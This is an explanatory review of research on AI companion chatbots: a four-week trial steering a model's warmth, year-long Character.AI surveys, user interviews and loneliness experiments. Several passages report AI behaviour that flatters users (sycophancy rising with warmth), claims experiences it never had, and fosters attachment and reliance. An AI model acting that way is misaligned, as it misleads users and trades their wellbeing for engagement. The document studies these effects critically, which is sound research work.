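The researchers varied the strength of the vector. At a setting of 1 they added all of it, at 0.5 they added half, and at 0 they left the model alone. At −0.5 and −1 they subtracted it, which made the model more formal than usual. In a calibration study, 297 people found that the AI became steadily more sociable as the setting rose, with little loss of coherence.

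A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. In simulated conversations, models with written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking when a user asked them to tone it down, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. However, the researchers tested this at settings of 1.5 and −1.5, which are stronger than any in the trial, so participants may have found the milder settings easier to override.

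Turning up the dial increased both the model's warmth and its sycophancy, or tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The average sycophancy score rose from 36.9 per cent at −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. Some effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the AI agreeing with people.

### Twenty conversations

Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings. They also randomly chose whether the person would discuss personal matters such as health, work and relationships, or debate UK policy with an AI that argued for one side. Half the participants had an AI with access to summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half had one that started fresh each day.

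After each conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and 1,303 of them completed another survey about a month later.

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 finished the four-week trial, and the dropout rate was similar at every setting. The trial therefore avoids the problem with Karotz, where ratings may have recovered because unhappy households had quit. But the researchers fixed the number of conversations and paid people to have them, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have used the AI more or less by choice.

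### The warm AI lost most of its lead

Kirk and colleagues mostly compare the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones. After the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold AI. By the 20th, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Enjoyment ratings for the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, a small loss of about three points out of 100 over the month. Ratings for the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly four points, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two. The fall is consistent with habituation and the rise with the mere-exposure effect, although people may also have learned how to get more out of the cold AI.

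The AI's warmth didn't affect how helpful people found it, at the start or later. So they seem to have tired a little of its manner without changing their minds about its usefulness.

Personal topics lost their appeal too. At first, people who discussed them rated the AI 2.7 points more engaging than people who debated policy did, but this gap shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, it would have closed by about the 13th conversation. Averaged over the month, the personal-topic group rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did.

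### Sadder to stop, but feeling less understood

Enjoyment of the warm AI declined, but some signs of attachment grew. The figures below are average differences over the month, on scales from 0 to 100. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Friday rating | Warm AI compared with cold | Personal topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0* | +1.9 |
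| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3* | +3.5* |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7* | +8.6* |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5* | +6.7* |

Sadness about stopping, the researchers' measure of separation distress, rose by 1.92 points a week across all conditions, while feeling understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Both changes were faster for people with a warmer AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that wanting grew while liking faded. They point out that excitement also wears off in healthy human relationships, but there the two people usually come to understand each other better.

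The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week. People rated their agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, this meant they would not talk to the AI over the weekend, but on the fourth it meant they would never talk to it again. The rise of 1.92 points a week is therefore a poor guide to how attachment grows. If it continued, the average would also pass the top of the scale within a year.

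The jump in the last week could still reflect attachment, since the threat of loss could have revealed a bond that had existed for weeks. But people may also have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine. In the exit survey, 93.2 per cent agreed that they had enjoyed the study.

Random assignment helps to separate these explanations. The study ended for everyone, so if warmth had no effect on attachment, sadness should have risen equally at every setting. The published estimates imply a rise of about 2.5 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.3 at the coldest, a difference of less than four points out of 100 over the three weeks between the first and last ratings. So the AI's warmth probably made people somewhat sadder to lose it, but most of the increase would have happened anyway. Letting a random half of the participants keep their AI after the fourth Friday would have shown how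 much of the sadness was about losing it.

Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since someone can be sad to finish a good novel without wanting to read it again. Another Friday statement, about wishing to talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, is a closer measure. The researchers averaged the answers with those to a statement about using the AI's information or advice, and called the result reliance. The gap in reliance between personal and political topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This could be an early sign of a safe haven, but the two groups are hard to compare because a debate about NHS reform gives people little advice to act on.

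At the end of the four weeks, people also rated how likely they were to seek companionship, emotional support or social interaction from AI in future. Those who had used the warm AI scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used the cold one, and personal topics raised the score by 7.4 points compared with political ones. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, where daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI only when the conversation turned personal.

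However, people may not act on the intentions they state. In the Princeton study, most people who had spent three weeks with Replika did not open it again once the payments stopped. Asking the people in this trial a month later what they had actually used would have been a stronger test.

### Who stayed to say goodbye

The researchers also included a test that didn't depend on ratings. After participants had finished every task, the researchers told them that the servers were about to shut down and let them either leave at once or have a last conversation with the AI. Their pay was the same either way, so participants who stayed to say goodbye spent extra time for no extra money.

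About 44 per cent stayed to say goodbye. They averaged 65.6 on the sadness scale, compared with 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the ratings reflected real sadness.

But many people say goodbye to a machine out of politeness or curiosity. After a single session, 28 per cent of people said goodbye. Only the remaining 16 percentage points could be due to a month of conversations, and even that is uncertain because the researchers did not randomise how long people spent with the AI. They recruited for the two studies separately, though from the same pool, and people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may already have been more likely to say goodbye to one.

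People were most likely to say goodbye to a moderately warm AI, but many also did so at the coldest setting, and the overall difference between warm and cold AIs was not significant. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious about how such a formal AI would handle a farewell. If so, curiosity probably explains some of the goodbyes at the other settings too. Of those who said goodbye at the coldest setting, 15.8 per cent felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

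### Why the warmest AI was not the most appealing

A setting of 0.5 had the strongest effects on enjoyment, attachment, interest in future AI companionship, and seeing the AI as a friend. These effects were weaker at a setting of 1.

The calibration study makes it unlikely that the warmest AI was simply less coherent. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. People may also have disbelieved the AI because the vector encouraged it to claim experiences it could not have had. For example, they might accept a chatbot's sympathy about how tiring a new baby is, but not its claim to have been up all night with its own. The trial can't separate these explanations because the vector increased humour, emotion, self-disclosure and claims of experience together.

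The researchers tested only five settings and fitted smooth curves through the results, so the true peak could be some way to either side of 0.5. This uncertainty affects their comparison with commercial models. They had another model score 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.27. They describe this as close to the setting with the greatest impact, but it is about halfway between the unaltered Llama and the 0.5 setting.

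People don't respond well to moderate warmth in every experiment. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that companionship behaviour slightly lowered ratings of likeability, humanlikeness and trust in a four-country sample. The drops tended to be larger among women, older people and those who used AI less often. These effects were very small, so they hardly contradict the trial, but they suggest that the best level of warmth depends on the user and the situation.

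### Memory mattered little

Memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or on their wellbeing, even though most people whose AI had a memory noticed the personalisation (83.6 per cent, compared with 33.0 per cent of the rest). This is surprising, because Mitsuku's poor memory seemed to be one reason people did not become friends with it.

Memory made the AI seem a little more like a friend, moving people's ratings by 3.0 points on a scale from tool to friend. Warmth moved them by 14.5 points, though the average stayed on the "tool" side. Memory and warmth also made AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 and 11.0 points respectively. People thought a warm AI knew them better even when it had no memory, so warmth may have given them much of the feeling that memory would have.

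In a later trial, memory also mattered less than one might expect. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how useful and competent they found it, had more to do with repeated conversations than with personalisation. Personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and how they shared information.

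This supports the earlier result but does not settle what memory does over a year. By the fifth day, the AI could draw on only four earlier conversations, and even the AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had no more than about 20. Akbulut and colleagues had also told their AI not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, after seeing it do so in a pilot. This precaution was sensible, but it may have limited the closeness that memory could have produced. An AI that remembers a user's divorce from two years ago may also be much harder to replace than one that remembers only the past week.

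### A month without a wellbeing benefit

Before and after the month, participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The AI's warmth made no detectable difference to either. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations on emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 on social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything more than a small average benefit or harm from a warmer AI.

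People's mood was 2.9 points higher immediately after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month and didn't extend to their general wellbeing.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.17). Compared with people who had only one session, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. The researchers conclude that personal conversations may take up time people could have spent on something that helped them more.

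That conclusion is less certain than the comparison between topics because it relies on the separate single-session group. It is also odd that arguing about policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Perhaps thinking about their own problems every weekday kept people worried, and the debates were a welcome distraction.

The result applies to a general-purpose AI, and one designed to help people might do better. In the six-week study that De Freitas cites, students with a wellness companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without one. In the four-week trial, by contrast, everyone talked to an AI, so comparing warm and cold AI would show no difference if both were equally good or equally bad for people.

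*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) concludes that an AI which agrees with people can make dealing with other humans less appealing. In one of its five studies, people talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group had no AI. The wellbeing questionnaires in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could have missed this effect, because someone could see his friends as often as before and be no lonelier, yet find them harder work. It would have been useful to ask about it, since the warmest AI in that trial was also the most sycophantic.

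### Four profiles and one extra case in 23

Averages can hide a minority who become dependent. To look for such a group, the researchers sorted people into four profiles by whether their enjoyment and sadness each rose or fell over the month.

| Enjoyment of the AI | Sadness when conversations ended | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 44.8% |
| Fell | Fell | 19.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 12.7% |
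| Fell | Rose | 23.4% |

Kirk and colleagues treat falling enjoyment combined with rising sadness as a possible sign of dependence. The figures differ slightly between versions of their paper, and the figure for this group is 23.0 per cent in another version.

The profile was more common among people with a warm AI. The version with 23.0 per cent gives an odds ratio of 1.28 and estimates one extra case for every 23 people who use a warm AI instead of a cold one. If 21 per cent of people with a cold AI have the profile, their odds of having it are 21 to 79, or about 0.27. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of about 0.34 for people with a warm AI, or a little over 25 per cent. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one person in 23. If 23 people switched from a cold AI to a warm one, about five would have had the profile anyway, one more would develop it, and the other 17 would not.

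The other version gives one extra case for every 20 people. When a warm AI with personal topics is compared with a cold AI with political ones, the two versions give one extra case for every 11 people and one for every 12.

The profile requires very little change, so these numbers are not the risk of developing a disorder. A woman would fit the profile if her enjoyment slipped from 70 to 69 and her sadness rose from 10 to 15 because the study was ending, even if she still liked the AI and was hardly upset to lose it. The sadness trend also rests on only four ratings, so a rating given on one bad Friday could put her in a different group. Even if nobody's feelings had changed, random variation would have put some people in each of the four profiles.

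The table gives a reason to doubt that liking and wanting usually diverge. Sadness rose for 68.2 per cent of people, and enjoyment fell for 42.5 per cent. If the two changes were independent, 29 per cent of people would have both (0.682 × 0.425), but only 23.4 per cent did. For most people, enjoyment and sadness moved in the same direction.

Random variation can't easily explain the difference between warm and cold AI, since it should affect both groups alike. Kirk and colleagues also compared the size of the trends, which is more informative than whether they went up or down, and found a wider gap between wanting and liking under companion-like conditions. Warm AI made a better first impression, so its ratings had further to fall, and it made people slightly sadder at the end. Small shifts like these across everyone would push a few more people into the profile, so the difference does not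 mean that warm AI created a distinct group of dependent users.

People with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship at the end, which again hints that wanting a companion can be separate from liking it. Heavy users of AI also reported more sadness and much more interest in future companionship than people who had rarely or never used it. Neither group reacted more strongly specifically to the combination of a warm AI and personal topics, so they may have had these tendencies before the trial.

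Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, presented the findings as "addiction-like patterns" in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The paper refers more cautiously to "early signals". That caution seems right, because the trial could hardly have detected most features of addiction. The researchers decided how often people talked to the AI, so nobody could lose control of their use, need more and more of it, or relapse after trying to stop.

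Nobody seems to have repeated the trial or followed up with its participants since. The single-session group answered questions a month after their only conversation, but the four-week group gave their last answers on the day they lost the AI, when any sadness was probably strongest. Repeating the survey a month later could have shown whether the people who stayed to say goodbye still missed the AI, had stopped thinking about it, or had found another.

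## Character.AI users one year later

Paying people to talk to a chatbot every day for a year would be expensive, so longer studies usually survey people who already use one by choice. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and followed up after an average of 362.5 days. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 331 still used chatbots and 108 had stopped.

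The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. Everyone had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The second round of surveys ended in May 2026.

Both surveys covered three kinds of involvement:

- Interaction intensity combines seven answers. Two are about behaviour: how long people chat each day, and how many chatbots they feel at ease talking to about private matters. The other five are levels of agreement with statements, such as that chatbots are part of their daily routine or that they would be sorry if chatbots were no longer available.
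- Companionship use means treating a chatbot as a friend, partner or other social contact, and not just as a game or a tool. The researchers asked people what they used chatbots for, and also had them describe the relationship in a few keywords.
- Self-disclosure here means how comfortable people feel telling a chatbot personal things. It doesn't record what they actually told it.

None of these is an attachment questionnaire. The intensity score comes closest, but it mixes use with feeling.

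### How many people carried on

Three-quarters of the people who returned to the study were still using chatbots, but nobody knows whether the 743 who did not return were. The share of the original 1,182 participants still using them could therefore be anywhere from 28 per cent (331 people), if everyone who did not return had stopped, to 91 per cent (1,074 people), if none of them had.

The researchers couldn't contact most of the people missing from the second survey, because almost 60 per cent of the original participants, or about 704 people, were no longer active on Prolific. Only about 39 were missing for some other reason. Leaving a survey website presumably has less to do with chatbots than quitting the Karotz study had to do with Karotz, so the true figure may well be closer to 75 per cent than to either extreme.

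The people who returned were not a random sample, though. Each extra standard deviation of intensity at the start cut the odds of returning by about 37 per cent, and happier people were also less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the results using a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning, but they acknowledge that it can't fully correct for unmeasured differences.

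A more basic limit is that all participants had used Character.AI for at least a month when they joined the study, and 49.5 per cent had used it for more than a year. The study therefore missed the early weeks, when many people try a companion and give up. It shows how often established users continue for another year, and new users are probably much less likely to last that long.

The surveys also asked about "character chatbots" in general, so someone who talked to one character the first year and a different one the next would count as a continuing user. The study therefore measures whether people kept using this kind of chatbot, not whether a bond with a particular character lasted.

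### Keeping one's rank

Zhang and colleagues describe "substantial continuity" in all three kinds of involvement. They predicted each measure at follow-up from all three measures at baseline, along with age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service. The figures below show how strongly each baseline measure predicted the same measure a year later.

| Measure | All 439 who returned | The 331 still using chatbots |
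|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Companionship use | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Two people who differed by one standard deviation in intensity at baseline, but were otherwise alike, would differ by an average of 0.43 standard deviations a year later. A figure of zero would mean that baseline intensity did not predict later intensity.

The figures for all 439 are lower partly because the researchers gave the 108 people who had stopped using the app a score of zero on every measure. This makes sense for use but less for self-disclosure. Someone who deleted the app because it kept crashing might be as willing as ever to confide in a chatbot, but would still score zero for self-disclosure.

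Intensity was the most persistent of the three measures when Zhang and colleagues put them on the same scale and looked at them one at a time. The figures were 0.42 for intensity, 0.29 for self-disclosure and 0.23 for companionship. Companionship use looks the most persistent before this rescaling, at 0.49, but that figure seems to be on a different scale from the others. At baseline, people either chose companionship as their main purpose or did not, so 0.49 appears to be the gap between those two groups a year later.

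These figures show that people tended to keep their rank, not that they stayed equally involved. d'Huart, Seker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* that people can hold their places relative to each other while the average rises or falls. Suppose three people chat for 30, 60 and 120 minutes a day, and a year later for 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Their ranking is the same, but each has cut down by five-sixths.

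On average, involvement seems to have faded somewhat. In the table below, daily time is scored from 1 (less than 10 minutes) to 6 (more than three hours), and the other answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Question or statement | Baseline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Character.AI | 2.69 | 2.24 |
| Chatbots are part of my daily routine | 4.45 | 3.93 |
| I am proud to tell people I use them | 4.03 | 2.84 |
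| I feel out of touch when I haven't used them for a while | 3.54 | 2.72 |
| I would be sorry if they were no longer available | 4.97 | 4.46 |
| I can be more open with them | 5.24 | 5.03 |

However, the baseline averages include all 1,182 participants, while the follow-up averages include only people who returned, and probably only those still using chatbots. Since intense users were less likely to return, some of the decline could have appeared even if nobody had changed. Comparing the same 331 people at both times would show how much of the decline came from people changing.

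If the pattern is real, it looks more like domestication than a bond breaking down. People felt almost as free to be open with chatbots as before, but their use of them, and especially their pride in it, had declined. On average, they didn't feel out of touch without chatbots, and may never have, but they still leaned towards being sorry to lose them. This is at most mild separation distress, since people might also be sorry to lose a favourite café.

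### Who stayed, and what they stayed for

Of the three kinds of involvement, only intensity predicted whether people would still be using chatbots a year later. Each extra standard deviation of intensity nearly doubled the odds of continued use (odds ratio 1.95). If someone of average intensity had a 75 per cent chance of continuing, the chance would be about 85 per cent for someone one standard deviation above average and about 61 per cent for someone one standard deviation below.

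Using chatbots for companionship or being willing to confide in them made no detectable difference to whether people kept using them. This is surprising if attachment is why people stay, because someone who confides in a companion seems to have more to lose than someone who uses it for fantasy adventures. Perhaps routine matters more, as it did for the families who gave their Roomba a regular job. But the intensity score includes how sorry people would be to lose chatbots, so attachment may explain some of the link between that score and continued use.

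Some people's reasons for using chatbots seem to have changed. Among the 331 who carried on, the number who described the relationship with keywords about companionship rose from 173 (52 per cent) to 217 (66 per cent). These keywords are better evidence of change than people's stated purposes, because the researchers asked for keywords the same way both times. For purposes, they first asked people to choose one from a list and later to rate each one separately.

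The rise applies only to people who kept using chatbots. If about half of the 108 who stopped had also described a companion at baseline, the number of people with a companion among everyone who returned for the follow-up would have fallen slightly, from roughly 227 to 217.

The keywords are also a generous measure of attachment. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, shows that the question listed "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, so two of the four suggested companionship. For the follow-up study, a language model sorted the answers under instructions to treat "helper, adviser, mentor" as partly social. This can't easily explain the rise, but many of the 217 may have meant something milder than a bond.

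Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship can grow out of repeated use, even among people who came for something else. This is plausible, but the evidence depends on how companionship is measured. Among people who kept using Character.AI, more intense users rated companionship as a more important purpose a year later, whatever their original purpose had been. But when the researchers judged companionship from people's keywords instead, the link was weak and not statistically significant (0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.24).

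### Lower wellbeing, by a very small amount

The surveys measured wellbeing with six statements on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and social support. Zhang and colleagues asked whether people who stayed heavily involved with chatbots had lower wellbeing a year later than their earlier wellbeing would predict.

The indirect association between earlier intensity and later wellbeing was about −0.03, the product of two other associations. People whose intensity was one standard deviation higher at baseline had intensity 0.42 standard deviations higher at follow-up, and people whose intensity was one standard deviation higher at follow-up had wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower than expected. The indirect association was −0.02 for self-disclosure and for companionship judged from keywords. For companionship judged from people's stated purposes, it was −0.01 and not statistically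 significant.

These associations are tiny. −0.03 standard deviations is well under a tenth of a point on the seven-point wellbeing scale. By comparison, people who differed by one standard deviation in wellbeing at baseline still differed by about 0.75 standard deviations a year later. A few people could have come to serious harm even with an average this small, but it gives no reason to think that most long-term users did.

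Zhang and colleagues suggest that social displacement explains the link. At follow-up, more intense users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of about −0.02.

Their abstract goes further and states that lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the links with wellbeing. The figures don't support this. The total association between intensity and wellbeing was about −0.08, and −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for in-person contact, so contact explained only about a quarter of it. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean contact explained it. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the remaining association was larger (−0.11) and statistically significant.

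The timing of the questions is a bigger problem. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, define a mediator as something that the supposed cause influences and that in turn influences the outcome. For displacement to be the mediator here, chatbot use would have to reduce people's contact with others, and that reduction would have to lower their wellbeing. But Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so their data can't show that anyone's contact had fallen.

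As with the heaviest ChatGPT users, something else could also cause all three. A move to a new city, for example, could leave someone with fewer people to see, lower spirits and more time for chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a separate 12-month study which found that loneliness can also come before chatbot use. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* raises the same objection to research on psychedelics, where a better mood might make people feel more connected to others, rather than the reverse.

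To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated people's chatbot use between the two surveys by mixing their baseline and follow-up scores in different proportions. The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing never reversed, but it weakened as the mix moved towards the baseline scores. Recent use may matter most, or people who are unhappy now may use chatbots more now. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations, and it couldn't include earlier in-person contact because there was no measure of it. Asking the same question about contact in both surveys would have been a simple improvement.

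### An earlier paper on probably the same people

The team had already published results from a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The survey used the same recruitment rules as the year-long study and overlapped in time with its start, and almost the same share of participants (49.9 per cent) had used the service for more than a year. Neither paper states how many people took part in both, but most of the 1,131 were probably among the 1,182 whom the researchers later tried to contact again, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

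In the earlier paper, the 12 per cent of people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the seven-point wellbeing scale than similar people who used them for other reasons. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensely or were more willing to confide in them, but it was not wider in either group when the researchers identified companionship from people's keywords.

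Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases people feel lonelier engaging with AI. A single survey can't show whether people became lonelier after they started using chatbots. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, so many of them may already have been lonely.

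Intensity by itself was associated with higher wellbeing in the earlier survey but slightly lower wellbeing in the year-long study. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the later analysis compared people who had started with the same level of wellbeing. Dropout may also help explain the change. Intense users and happy people were both less likely to return, so the second survey probably lost many people who were both. Some of them may have tended to agree with survey statements, which would have raised their scores for both chatbot use and happiness. Among the 237 people who also gave the researchers their chat histories, intense users were no happier than others.

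The year-long study also helps explain an earlier finding. In the single survey, people who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that continued use might deepen engagement. But the follow-up found that less intense users tended to stop. Because of this survivorship bias, long-standing users would be more intense even if nobody's engagement deepened. How long people had already used the service also did not predict how intensely they would use it a year later, after accounting for their starting intensity. This favours survivorship bias over deepening engagement as the explanation for most of the pattern.

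### Bonds that deepened, settled or ended

Interviews give some idea of why people's involvement changed, which the survey scores can't show. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some used apps like Replika, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

For some people the relationship had deepened. One participant created a character to help with a new healthcare job they knew very little about. The participant talked to the character every day, the conversation drifted away from work, and the participant eventually began calling it a friend. Another started by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up relying on several chatbots for emotional support. These cases fit the idea that companionship can grow out of practical use, although the second looks more like growing reliance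 on chatbots in general than a bond with one.

Other relationships had continued with less contact. One participant talked to their companion less often after getting married, and much less sexually. But they still felt bonded to it and liked to check up on it, comparing it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Their intensity score would probably have fallen even though they still cared about the companion. Wanting to check up on it sounds more like caregiving than seeking comfort.

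Some people stopped because they had got what they needed. One participant used a therapy chatbot every day for six months to make sense of their social interactions, then deleted it after realising they could do this alone. They compared it to successful therapy, though they still felt safer telling some things to an AI than to people. In the Character.AI study, this person would have scored zero, the same as someone who had quit out of boredom.

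Another participant said that opening up to an AI had made them more confident and more eager for social contact in general. This is close to the effect a secure base should have. But they couldn't tell whether the change came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through their problems, and one person's impression is weak evidence either way.

Shared history made some companions harder to replace. One participant's chatbot had stored memories of someone who had since died, and it occasionally mentioned that person. The participant found this comforting because they no longer felt alone in remembering the person. A better chatbot without those memories would presumably have been a poor substitute.

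The interviews can't show how common any of these paths is. Eom and Renner recruited all their participants from Reddit forums about AI companions (including "MyBoyfriendIsAI"), which people who lost interest years ago are unlikely to visit. The participants were also describing their experiences from memory, and someone who has stopped using a chatbot may prefer to remember outgrowing it rather than getting bored with it.

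Participants' predictions are even less certain. One participant was using Claude to cope with a stressful period and said they would stop once they no longer needed it. Eom and Renner interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't check whether the participant had stopped.

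## Loneliness and chatbot companionship over a year

Many people keep using a companion chatbot for a year, but that doesn't mean it still helps them. One woman in Osaka still wanted to keep her robot after 18 months, though she was nearly as lonely as before. Psychologists define loneliness as a painful gap between the social contact people have and the contact they want, so people who live with others can still be lonely. Researchers can ask how lonely people feel right now or how lonely they have felt in general, and their findings about chatbots differ depending on which they ask.

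### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities. Higher scores mean more loneliness.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
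| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points both for people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and for people who talked to a human stranger. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a noticeable difference, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The stranger was also another person doing a paid online task, which is a weak example of human company.

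The researchers recruited 601 people but excluded 305 who failed a comprehension check, mostly because a question about the survey confused them. The results were similar with those people included.

In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people about loneliness only after they had chatted, because people who rate their loneliness both before and after a 15-minute chat may guess what the researchers hope to find. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion, compared with 36.9 among those who had talked to a chatbot that could only help with grammar, unit conversion and simple sums. In another experiment, the limited chatbot left people's loneliness almost unchanged, so the difference probably reflects real relief from the companion rather than loneliness caused by an unhelpful chatbot.

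### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The companion ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who finished, loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six, so after a small novelty effect there was little sign that people got used to the chats.

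Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but this decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. Loneliness fell by 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and by 1.4 points a day among 362 people who only answered the loneliness questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. The chatbot group was less lonely after its chats than the comparison group, but this gap did not grow over the week.

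The relief seems to have worn off by the next day. The chatbot group's loneliness score just before a chat averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. People who had talked to the companion the day before were therefore apparently no less lonely than people who had no companion. De Freitas later described the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

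A widower who feels less lonely for an hour every evening has a better evening, even if he wakes up as lonely as ever. But the experiment lasted only seven days, so it can't show whether he would still get that relief a year later.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026, *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*) tested whether daily chats reduce loneliness in general. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

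The students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the approximate drops in loneliness. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that the researchers then kept the chat rooms open for another week and looked at who came back.

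| Daily activity | Fall in loneliness | Carried on in the extra week |
|---|---|---|
| Texting another student | About 9% | 33% |
| Texting Sam | About 2% | 14% |
| Writing one sentence | About 2% | 3% |

A fall of 9 per cent is modest and would take a student from a score of 40 to about 36. The intervention was very cheap, but Sam did no better than a one-sentence diary.

Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. A significant fall in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, and Li and colleagues write only that texting a peer "may be more effective". They had expected the chatbot to do about as well as the peer, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

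The researchers had a language model rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam showed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why it failed. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, a chatbot that only comforts people may reduce their loneliness less than one they feel they can look after, although nobody tested this.

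A simpler explanation is that the benefit may have come from meeting someone rather than from the texting itself. A fellow student can become a friend, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. Loneliness is a gap between the contact people have and the contact they want, and a new friend narrows that gap directly.

De Freitas raises two doubts about the comparison. The human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and even a short meeting could make a stranger's messages feel more personal. It was also unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but Li told Hepburn that Sam did have a memory, which resolves that doubt.

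*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. But this was true in all three groups, and those who texted a peer improved anyway. The bigger concern is whether the result applies to lonelier people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

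### Why the experiments seem to disagree

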